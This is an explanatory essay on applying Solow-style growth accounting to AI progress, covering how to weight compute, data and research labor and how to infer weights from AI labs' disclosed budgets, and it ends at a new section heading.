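# Weighting compute, data and research labor in growth accounting for AI capability

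## Where growth-accounting weights come from and why AI has none ready

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output among its causes. An analyst measures how fast the output and each input grew, multiplies each input's growth by a weight, and subtracts the total from the output's growth. The remainder is called the residual. Economists mostly apply the method to national economies, where the output is gross domestic product, the inputs are capital and labor, and the residual is also called total factor productivity (TFP). The residual includes the effects of new technology and better organization, but also measurement error and the effects of any input the analyst left out, so reading it as technical progress, as many people do, is generous. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, repeats an older description of it as a "measure of our ignorance".

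Researchers have recently applied growth accounting to artificial intelligence. The output is capability, meaning how well AI models perform across a range of tasks, and the inputs are computing power ("compute"), training data and researchers' labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading AI companies, or labs, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Models have improved more than larger training runs can explain. Researchers call the unexplained part algorithmic progress and, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, usually estimate it the way economists estimate TFP.

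*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) borrows explicitly from growth accounting. It reports experiments in which people did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with help from language models. The total productivity effect over calendar time was 0.083. Growth in training compute accounted for 0.048 of that, and the paper calls the remaining 0.035 "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". This remainder includes users getting better at working with the models, which is not a property of the models themselves.

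The split between compute and algorithms matters for forecasts, such as how AI would progress if the supply of chips stopped growing. If better algorithms produced most of the past gains, progress might continue at about its old pace, perhaps faster if AI systems take over part of the research. If compute produced most of them, progress would slow sharply. An analyst needs the weights to judge which of these is closer to the truth, because the growth rates of the inputs are not enough.

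### Solow's identity

The standard weights come from a paper that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957. Start with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields:

Y = A·F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The function F describes how capital and labor combine, and A is a multiplier for everything that raises output while K and L stay the same. Taking natural logarithms gives ln Y = ln A + ln F(K, L). Differentiating with respect to time, and writing g(X) for the growth rate of X, gives

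g(Y) = g(A) + ε(K)·g(K) + ε(L)·g(L)

where ε(K) = (∂Y/∂K)·(K/Y), and likewise for labor. The term ε(K) is the output elasticity of capital: the percentage rise in output from a one percent rise in capital while labor stays fixed. Moving the input terms to the other side leaves the residual, g(A) = g(Y) − ε(K)·g(K) − ε(L)·g(L).

The derivation so far uses only calculus, so the correct weight on an input is its output elasticity for any smooth F, under free markets or central planning. But nobody can observe an output elasticity. To know ε(K) directly, an analyst would have to know what output would have been with one percent more capital, and the only output on record is what the economy produced with the capital it had.

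Solow used prices to get around this. A competitive firm keeps renting machines until the last one brings in just what it costs. If p is the price of output and r the rental price of a machine, that means p·(∂Y/∂K) = r. Multiply both sides by K, divide by pY, and the left side becomes the elasticity:

ε(K) = rK / pY

The right side is capital's factor share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. By the same steps, labor's elasticity is the wage bill divided by income. Economists can therefore use the national accounts to calculate how much output would change if an input changed, which they can't observe directly.

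This step relies on competition. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook chapter on official productivity measures, also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. By Euler's theorem, the elasticities then sum to one, so payments to capital and labor exactly use up income. Hulten argues that the residual can be derived without constant returns, but statisticians need the assumption to calculate a price for capital. Firms usually own the machines they use and pay no rent on them, so BLS has no market price to record. One common method is to assign capital all the income left after wages, which works only if the shares sum to one.

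The assumption of competition is harder to drop. Suppose a firm sells at 20 percent above marginal cost. It hires until the wage equals marginal cost times the last worker's extra output, so labor's share of revenue is the true elasticity divided by 1.2. An elasticity of 0.6 then gives a share of 0.5, and the error ends up in the residual. Hulten sees no way to avoid this bias within Solow's approach, which relies on prices to measure marginal products.

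BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in US private nonfarm business rose 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital input rose 2.7 percent and labor input rose 1.1 percent. Combined inputs rose 1.7 percent, which implies a weight of about 0.38 on capital and 0.62 on labor. BLS bases the weights on each input's share of total costs, averaged over the current and previous years. Subtracting the growth in combined inputs from the growth in output leaves 0.9 percent for total factor productivity. BLS publishes 0.8 percent because it uses less rounded figures.

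If the weight on capital had been 0.6 instead, combined inputs would have grown by 2.1 percent and the residual would have shrunk to about 0.5. The change is no larger because the growth rates of capital and labor differed by only 1.6 percentage points. Shifting weight from one input to another changes the residual by the amount shifted times the gap between their growth rates. When all inputs grow equally fast, any weights that sum to one give the same residual, but in AI the growth rates can be very far apart.

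Economists disagreed for decades about the size of the productivity residual even though they had prices for nearly everything, and AI researchers start from a worse position. Many early studies found that productivity explained most growth. Jorgenson and Griliches disputed this in 1967, and later work that tracked the composition of inputs more closely has tended to support them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates each input's contribution as its growth times its share, now attributes most growth to inputs. Of average growth of 2.33 percent a year from 1997 to 2024, it attributes 1.10 points to capital, 0.58 to labor and 0.65 to TFP (BEA 2026).

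### Payments without a price for capability

Some of the payments exist, since chips have rental prices and researchers have wages. But Solow's condition also requires p, the price of a unit of output, and the output here is capability, which no lab sells by the unit. Labs sell subscriptions and access to models, and they buy chips and hire people because they expect those sales to grow. Cunningham and colleagues note that most lab budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The rent on a chip therefore reflects a forecast of what future products will earn. Two labs could get the same gain in capability from a thousand extra chips and still bid very different amounts for them, because one has more customers or more patient investors.

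If a lab minimizes the cost of reaching some target, we can still infer something from its spending about the relative contributions of compute, data and research labor. But cost minimization is an assumption about how labs behave, and it tells us less than Solow's result does.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, goes some way towards constructing the missing price, but it cannot supply the weights. The paper estimates total US production of AI, covering both the running of models and the research and training behind them, and adjusts for quality by tracking what developers charge for access at a fixed level of performance. On these estimates, raw compute capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted output by more than 2,000 percent. But the price of a given level of performance is a poor guide to what a lab would earn from advancing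 the frontier by one more step. The quality adjustment also uses the pace of algorithmic progress, which is the residual an analyst would need the weights to calculate.

Data is the hardest input to weight, because labs never paid for most of what they train on, and giving that data a factor share of zero would imply that models learned nothing from it.

### Capability has no unit of its own

Unlike wheat measured in bushels or output measured in constant dollars, AI capability has no natural zero and no scale on which doubling the number means doubling the quantity. This directly affects the weights.

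The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) into a single number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150, and it says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, explains why the scale is arbitrary. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope. The predicted scores stay the same if one adds the same number to every C and D, or halves every C and D and doubles every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set a scale by choosing the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, and GPT-5 scores about 2.65 on that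 scale.

The elasticity of capability with respect to training compute depends on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues regress ECI on the logarithm of compute and get a slope of about 6.5 index points per log point of compute. A log point is a unit of growth in natural logarithms (a tripling is about 1.10). An elasticity also requires percentage growth in capability, so someone has to choose a measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of ECI, which makes the elasticity 6.5. If the measure is ECI itself, a model at 150 has an elasticity of 6.5/150, or about 0.04. A third option is the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organization METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. When ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which puts the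 elasticity near 0.9.

These are the same models, the same compute and the same regression line. None of the three numbers is the true one.

Squaring a capability index doubles every elasticity, so an analyst can make the elasticities add up to one, or to anything else, by choosing a scale. Constant returns, which tied the weights together in the ordinary economy, is therefore no longer a claim about the world. Only the relative weights are meaningful, because a change of scale multiplies all the elasticities at any given point by the same factor. If capability responds twice as strongly to compute as to data on one scale, it does so on every scale.

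However, whether an elasticity is stable enough to use over ten years of data also depends on the index. The slope of ECI on log compute has looked roughly steady over many orders of magnitude, which gives a roughly constant elasticity for the exponential of ECI but a falling one for ECI itself.

### Training and research

The term "AI progress" covers two kinds of production, which Cunningham and colleagues separate. In the training stage, a lab uses compute, data and its current algorithms to produce a model with some level of capability. In the research stage, people and machines produce better algorithms. Each stage has its own inputs and residual, and needs its own weights.

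For the training stage, let T be training compute, D data and A algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, A has tripled. On the usual assumption that algorithms and compute enter only as the product A·T, a doubling of A is worth exactly as much as a doubling of T, and the accounting identity becomes

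g(C) = ε(T)·[g(T) + g(A)] + ε(D)·g(D)

Solving for g(A) gives the residual of the training stage, in units of compute:

g(A) = [g(C) − ε(D)·g(D)] / ε(T) − g(T)

Expressing the residual this way makes it independent of the capability scale. Suppose that, ignoring data, a year brings 15 more ECI points and a fourfold rise in training compute, which is 1.39 log points. Compute accounts for 6.5 × 1.39, or about 9 ECI points. Dividing the other 6 points by 6.5 gives 0.92 log points, or a 2.5-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. Measured in time horizons, the year's growth is 2.08 log points, of which compute accounts for 1.25. Dividing the remaining 0.83 by the slope of 0.9 also gives 0.92. The result still depends heavily on the weight on compute. If the true ECI slope were 8 points instead of 6.5, the same year would leave only about 0.49 log points for algorithms.

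Holding capability fixed avoids part of the problem, because g(C) is then zero and only the ratio of the data weight to the compute weight remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its performance on raw text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is for small models, though, and there is evidence that efficiency has grown faster at large scale.

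If the benefit of better algorithms depends on the amount of compute, the product A·T is the wrong formula. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, C = min(A, T)·T, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. When A is larger than T, capability is T squared and the true elasticity of compute is 2. An analyst who assumes an elasticity of 1 attributes half of the growth to compute and the other half to algorithmic progress, yet better algorithms would not raise capability at all if compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, which is that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept scaling, and might find other kinds if compute ran short. Solow's setup has the same weakness, since A multiplies the whole function and shifts output by the same proportion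 at every combination of inputs.

The research stage takes the growth of A as its output. Its inputs are human researchers, experimental compute (chips that run trials instead of the final training run of a released model) and AI research labor, meaning AI systems that do research work and need compute of their own to run. Weighted together, these make up research effort, R. A simple form is

g(A) = P·R^λ

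Here P is research productivity, and its growth is the residual of the research stage. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. When λ is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of AI research, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If the rate of progress held steady while effort tripled, then with λ equal to one, research productivity fell by two-thirds each year, meaning that ideas got harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues did not know how labs divide their spending among the inputs, but that hardly affected this estimate, because researchers and experimental chips were both growing about threefold a year. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of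 its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. With one input growing that fast, the growth of research effort now depends heavily on that input's weight.

Algorithmic efficiency is both the residual of the training stage and the stock that research builds up. A wrong weight on training compute therefore distorts the measured output of the research stage, even if researchers and experiments are weighted correctly.

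Compute is an input to both stages, so "the weight on compute" is ambiguous unless one specifies the stage. An extra chip can enlarge a training run, which raises capability immediately, or run experiments, which raise it later through better algorithms. An accountant working only on the training stage would attribute that later gain to algorithms, even though it required chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves a full accounting of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

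### Weights that move

An elasticity is a local quantity, and it can drift as inputs grow. How much it drifts depends on the production function. The simplest choice is Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A·K^α·L^β

Here the elasticities are the exponents α and β, whatever the quantities of K and L. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of teaching notes, presents Solow's model in this form, with exponents that sum to one. An analyst who uses this form needs only one set of weights for all periods.

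The property that Cobb-Douglas fixes in advance is the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how readily one input replaces another:

σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(MPL/MPK)

MPL and MPK are the marginal products of labor and capital. In a competitive market their ratio equals the wage divided by the rental price of capital, so σ is the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labor when labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to capital. The inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. In a Cobb-Douglas production function, σ equals one.

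A CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution) lets σ take other values:

Y = A·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter a, between zero and one, sets the relative importance of the inputs. The output elasticity of capital is now

ε(K) = a·K^ρ / [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]

and it changes with the ratio of K to L. Put a at one half and begin with equal amounts of both inputs, so that each has a weight of 0.5. Then let capital grow tenfold while labor stays put. With σ at 0.5, capital's weight falls to 0.09, because labor has become the bottleneck. With σ at 2 it rises to 0.76. Under Cobb-Douglas it remains 0.5.

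AI labs have multiplied their chips many times over, so if experimental compute and researchers are complements, a weight on compute that was right in 2020 may be much too high by 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes they are complements, with σ between zero and one across research tasks, but this is a modeling choice not based on measurement. Official statisticians mostly don't need to know σ, because when an input's elasticity changes in a competitive economy, its share of income changes too, and BLS picks up the change in the next year's accounts. AI analysts have no such correction, so they have to assume or estimate σ.

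In place of factor shares they have turned to several substitutes:

- Laboratory budgets, where an input's share of spending stands in for its elasticity on the assumption that labs buy their inputs efficiently.
- Cobb-Douglas exponents that the analyst assumes in advance or borrows from the factor shares of another industry.
- Regressions that fit a production function to the records of past models and labs.
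- Training experiments, in which researchers vary compute or data and measure how far performance moves.
- Shadow prices, which value an input nobody bought, such as most training data, by its effect on output.
- The judgement of researchers, who estimate how much their progress would change with more or less of an input, sometimes alongside trials that actually change it.

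## Weights from laboratory budgets

A few AI labs have had to publish what they spend on chips and staff. If a lab does its research as cheaply as it can, each input's share of that spending can serve as its weight.

A lab that spends $75 million on experimental compute and $25 million on researchers would pay $0.75 million for one percent more compute and $0.25 million for one percent more staff. If the lab has chosen its mix well, an extra dollar advances its research equally whether it goes to compute or staff, because otherwise the lab would have moved money from one to the other. One percent more compute therefore raises research effort three times as much as one percent more staff. If one percent more of both raises research effort by one percent, the output elasticities of compute and staff must be 0.75 and 0.25, the same as their budget shares.

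Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. Let research effort R depend on inputs X_1 to X_n with prices p_1 to p_n, and let the lab minimize the cost of reaching some target level of R. At the cheapest mix, every input satisfies

p_i = μ·∂R/∂X_i

The multiplier μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort, and it is the same whichever input the lab uses to get that unit. Multiplying both sides by X_i gives the lab's spending on input i. Dividing by spending on all inputs gives the cost share:

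S_i = p_i·X_i / Σ_j p_j·X_j = (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i / Σ_j (∂R/∂X_j)·X_j

The multiplier has cancelled. With constant returns to scale, Euler's theorem makes the last sum equal to R, so

S_i = (∂R/∂X_i)·(X_i/R) = ε_i

The proof doesn't use a price for R, so it works for research that nobody sells. It also doesn't depend on how much the lab expects a better model to earn. A lab with optimistic investors will aim for a higher R and spend more on everything, but its cost shares still equal the elasticities at whatever mix it buys. But the proof requires that each p_i is what one more unit would actually cost the lab, and that the lab can buy that unit.

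Without constant returns, budgets determine the ratios between the weights but not their sum. If doubling every input multiplies output by 2^ν, the elasticities sum to ν, and each equals ν times the input's cost share, S_i. If ν is 0.5, an input with a cost share of 0.75 has an elasticity of 0.375. Cunningham and colleagues regard constant returns as harmless in the research stage because R, like capability, has no natural scale. An analyst can define R so that it doubles when all inputs double, and use λ to account for duplicated work.

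Using a lab's cost shares as weights is fine as long as the best mix of inputs is the same at every scale, and it may not be. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs get larger. If it does, the shares are right only for a lab of that size, and an analyst can't apply them to a year when training runs are ten times larger.

The same result lets an analyst measure the growth of research effort without counting chips or people. Spending on research and development (R&D) grows because input prices rise or because the lab buys more, so Cunningham and colleagues subtract price growth from spending growth. Suppose spending triples in a year, a rise of 1.10 log points, while chip prices fall by 0.30 and wages rise by 0.10. If compute's cost share is 0.75, prices fell by 0.20 on average and research effort grew by 1.30. If the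 share is 0.5, effort grew by 1.20. The analyst therefore still needs the cost shares to average the price changes. Cunningham and colleagues add that no existing price index fits a business whose compute prices fall rapidly while its wages do not.

### Cost shares and revenue shares

Solow divided the payments to an input by revenue. Robert Hall's *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* (1990) argues for dividing them by total cost instead. With constant returns, a firm that sells at 20 percent above marginal cost has total costs equal to its revenue divided by 1.2. If labor's share of revenue is 0.5, its share of cost is 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, which is the true elasticity of output with respect to labor.

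Hall also had a test for bad weights. Technology should not improve because a government buys more weapons, so if the residual rises with military spending, the analyst has miscalculated it. Residuals based on revenue shares often failed such tests. Cost shares remove the error from market power but not the error from increasing returns. Hall took the failures that remained with cost shares as a sign of increasing returns.

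Hall worried about firms whose revenue exceeded their costs, but AI labs have mostly spent more than they earned. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed its shares in January 2026, had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI. R&D compute alone cost $142 million, or 2.7 times revenue. If that revenue share were an elasticity, one percent more compute would raise output by 2.7 percent.

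Assigning capital whatever income remains after wages, as statisticians usually do, works no better. MiniMax paid its staff $48 million, which left $5 million of revenue, so labor would get a weight of 0.91 and all other inputs, including chips, would share 0.09. Z.ai, another Chinese developer that listed in the same month, had revenue of $27 million and staff costs of $72 million in the first half of 2025, so labor would get a weight of 2.7 and capital a weight of minus 1.7.

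Revenue shares are still not usable after a lab's sales catch up with its costs and these absurdities disappear. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute cost in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of compute cost. Compute's share of revenue fell from about 1.45 to 0.48 in six months. Higher sales alone could produce that fall, even if compute's contribution to research did not change.

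### What the labs have disclosed

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Better records have appeared since, because MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts before listing on the stock market. Epoch AI has divided their spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, and has made a similar breakdown for Anthropic from press reports. In the table below, labor's share is staff pay divided by the sum of staff pay and R&D compute spending.

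| Lab and period | R&D compute | Pay | Labor's share | What the pay figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $48m | 25% | Staff, stock included |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $72m | 28% | Staff, stock included |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100m | $2,900m at most | 41% at most | All costs except compute |

The pay figures for the two Chinese labs include sales and accounting staff, who should not count toward a weight for research labor. If researchers earned half of MiniMax's pay bill, labor's share would be 14 percent instead of 25. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to report researchers, engineers and levels of seniority separately, which would settle this. There could also be an error in the other direction, because some of the $86 million MiniMax spent on things other than compute and staff may have bought research inputs, such as data.

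MiniMax's compute bill is also somewhat uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. The two figures can't both be right. If the twelve-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent evenly, nine months cost about $106 million, and labor's share rises to 31 percent.

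Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. It started from a reported loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It subtracted $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Its table lists the remaining $2.9 billion as staff, but that figure also includes rent, marketing, lawyers and anything else that isn't compute.

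Anthropic's S-1 allows a rough check of Epoch AI's ceiling on labor's share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) puts the operating loss at $2.1 billion, so costs other than compute came to about $0.9 billion. If 60 percent of the compute went to R&D, as in Epoch AI's split for the full year, labor's share was at most 40 percent, which is very close to Epoch AI's ceiling.

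The ceiling on labor's share is much looser for the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers. If the rest was all R&D, that is at least $6 billion. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion imply total operating costs of $16.98 billion, of which about $8 billion was not compute. Labor's share could therefore be as high as 57 percent. The true figure is probably well below that, because the $8 billion also includes donations and the ordinary costs of selling to a very fast-growing customer base.

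OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the reported figures as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with about half of the costs paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Those payments cover serving customers as well as research, so they can't be used to calculate a weight for compute.

### Which compute to count

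OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how much the weight on labor depends on which other costs an analyst includes. Using press reports of documents shown to investors, Epoch AI lists $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for "research compute". It gives no figure for salaries. If they were $0.7 billion, a figure that is not firmly confirmed, they would make up 41 percent of combined spending on salaries and research compute.

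But the $1 billion is an accounting charge that spreads the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. With salaries of $0.7 billion, labor's share drops to 26 percent. (If the charge also included half of the previous year's spending, and spending had tripled, the 2024 amount would be $1.5 billion.) Epoch AI then adds the $3 billion of training compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. This brings R&D compute to $5 billion and lowers labor's share to 12 percent.

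The label "training" is misleading here, because Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu checked whether the Chinese labs spend their compute in a similar way. They took R&D compute spending from the two prospectuses and matched it to the models each company released about a quarter later. To find the cost of the final training runs, they estimated how many operations each model needed, then divided by the speed of the chips and by the fraction of that speed a lab achieves in practice. They priced the resulting chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against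 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single product. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02, a video model, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their median of $18 million is about 40 percent of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio falls to about 12 percent, but this is an underestimate because the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. All three ratios have wide error bars, but final runs are a minority of the spending in every case. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

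The research stage should include only researchers and experimental compute, which is R&D compute minus the final runs. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experimental compute, so labor's share is 13 percent if the salary figure is right. Applying Denain and Wu's ratios to the accounts in the table raises labor's share from 25 to 30 percent at MiniMax and from 28 to 31 percent at Z.ai. The periods do not match exactly, and some of the work counted as experimental here, such as generating synthetic data, arguably produces an input to the training stage.

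The training stage needs a different budget, made up of final runs and data but not researchers' pay. Combining OpenAI's $0.7 billion of salaries with $0.5 billion of final runs would give a labor share of nearly 60 percent, but would mix the two stages. Cottier and colleagues' estimated labor share of a third is also a share of the cost of training models, so it is not directly comparable with the shares in the table. Compute that serves customers belongs to neither stage.

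Experiments often use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and machines sit idle between runs. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar of experimental compute may therefore buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training. This doesn't distort the weights, since the theorem needs dollars, but it does affect the input's growth rate. If a lab learns to keep its experimental chips busy, its experimental compute grows even if its bill stays the same.

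A lab's shares may also depend on whether it is at the frontier. A frontier lab has to find out for itself which ideas work, while a follower can copy some of those findings and spend less on experiments. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, and they draw no conclusion from only three labs. Still, the two labs with the most detailed accounts are both followers, so it's risky to use their weights for OpenAI or Anthropic.

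### When the recorded price is the wrong price

The theorem is about the cost of the next chip and the next researcher, but accounts record what a lab paid for the ones it already has. A large part of what it paid researchers may be stock. Nolan reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion before stock-based pay and non-cash donations, and an operating loss of $693 million after them. Stock-based pay was therefore at most about $2.3 billion.

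Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If they earned an assumed average of $400,000 a year in cash, their cash pay for half a year would be $1.06 billion. With $6 billion spent on R&D compute, labor would be 15 percent of the combined total. If the whole $2.3 billion was stock pay, adding it would raise labor's share to 36 percent. Counting stock could therefore more than double the weight on labor. The 12 percent for OpenAI leaves stock out.

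Even when the accounts include stock, its cost is not obvious. Companies generally record a grant at its value on the day they make it. Anthropic's reported valuation was about $965 billion after its funding round in May 2026, and by October the press expected it to list at $1.5 trillion or more. Employees who received stock in the spring may therefore have earned far more than the accounts show. For those employees, the grant-date value is still closer to what the theorem requires, because it is what the owners thought they were giving up. But the theorem is about the next researcher to be hired, and in October that researcher would cost October's prices.

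Chips raise a different problem, because a lab may be unable to buy as many as it wants. Adding a limit on experimental compute E to the lab's problem changes the condition for the cheapest mix to

p_E + κ = μ·∂R/∂E

κ is what the lab would pay, on top of the price, for permission to buy one more unit. The true weight on compute depends on p_E + κ, but the accounts contain only p_E. In the example at the start of this section, compute was 75 percent of the budget. If a chip were worth twice its price to that lab, compute's correct weight would be 150/175, or 0.86. US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy, so the bias is likely to affect MiniMax and Z.ai in particular.

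It is harder to tell whether the American labs are rationed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. With that much money, it could have paid for much more than $9 billion of compute in half a year, if the compute had been available at a price it liked. But Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and it may have been saving for them.

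Under a long contract, the price a lab pays for compute can be well above or below what the compute is worth to it. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total, 70 percent of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a lab has signed such a contract, the cost of one more experiment is the value of what the chips could otherwise have done, such as serving paying customers, rather than the rent. That cost is far above the contract price when demand exceeds capacity, and almost nothing when the lab has reserved too much.

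Anthropic's first-half figures suggest how large this effect might be. The company took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, a ratio of more than five to one. If one more chip had earned as much as the average chip, the true cost of research compute would have been several times the recorded cost. The next chip surely earned less than the average, and perhaps nothing at quiet hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which is consistent with a chip being worth more when demand is high.

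Researchers are also scarce, and hiring them costs more than their pay. A lab has to find them, and its existing staff lose working time to interviews and training. If recruiting a researcher costs h, the interest rate is r and a fraction q of researchers leave each year, then one researcher costs about w + (r + q)·h a year, where w is annual pay. If pay is $1 million, hiring costs $1 million, interest is 10 percent and 20 percent of researchers leave each year, a researcher costs $1.3 million a year, and a recorded labor share of 25 percent should be about 30 percent. These costs are significant at a lab whose headcount grows 2.5-fold in a year, because at least 60 percent of its staff at the end of the year are new. Including them raises the weight on labor, which is the opposite of the effect of rationed chips.

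Labs also buy compute before they earn the revenue meant to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly four times its reported revenue for 2025. The timing alone does not invalidate cost shares, because research is always an investment and a lab can still choose its inputs well. But cost shares can mislead when an input has a second purpose. A lab may rent chips because it expects to need them for customers next year, and let its researchers use them until then. Part of the rent then pays for the option to serve those customers, and an analyst who charges all of it to research gives compute too much weight. If a third of the $75 million in the example bought that option, compute's weight would be 50/75, or 0.67.

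The infrastructure plans in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cost far more than the labs' current profits. Investors who cover the difference do not distort cost shares if the lab can spend their money on anything, because the relative prices of chips and people stay the same.

Outside financing distorts budget shares when it is tied to one input, and there is evidence that this happens with compute. Cape Fear Advisors describe a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic and owns part of it, has given the company a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. A lab can't use its researchers as collateral. If such deals make compute cheaper than its recorded price, a sensible lab will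 buy more of it, including for uses worth less than that price. If compute accounts for $75 of every $100 a lab records spending, a hidden discount of 20 percent would lower compute's true weight from 0.75 to 60/85, or 0.71.

### What spending says about a lab's beliefs

Cunningham and colleagues argue that a lab's cost shares are somewhat informative even if the lab fails to minimize costs, because they reflect its beliefs about marginal products. Labs run experiments constantly and know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders do. If a lab spends three dollars on experimental compute for every dollar on researchers, its managers presumably think the last dollar spent on each is about equally productive.

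Even if labs value their inputs correctly, their budgets can understate compute's weight when chips are rationed. A lab that knows another chip is worth twice its price but can't get one spends as much as a lab that thinks the chip is worth its price. Cunningham and colleagues call the cost share a "revealed-preference bound". It is a lower bound on compute's weight if chips are rationed and every other price is right. If there are also hidden discounts or hiring costs, the true weight could be above or below the cost share. Managers' beliefs may also be wrong in the same direction at every lab, since the labs hire from one another and watch what their rivals buy.

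Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the assumption of a well-run lab in the opposite direction, to reason from weights to spending. He takes a formula with a weight of 0.55 on research labor and 0.45 on R&D compute, and argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. If labs optimize that closely, their budgets should also match the formula, but labor's share of the disclosed budgets is much lower than 0.55. Part of the gap arises because Tadepalli counts the work of AI systems as labor, while labs pay for that work through their compute bills. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*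 (2026). Moving 12 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute to labor would raise labor's share from 25 to 34 percent. The rest of the gap means that either the formula's weight on labor is too high or a researcher costs MiniMax much more than its accounts record.

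## Cobb-Douglas weights assumed in advance or borrowed from other industries

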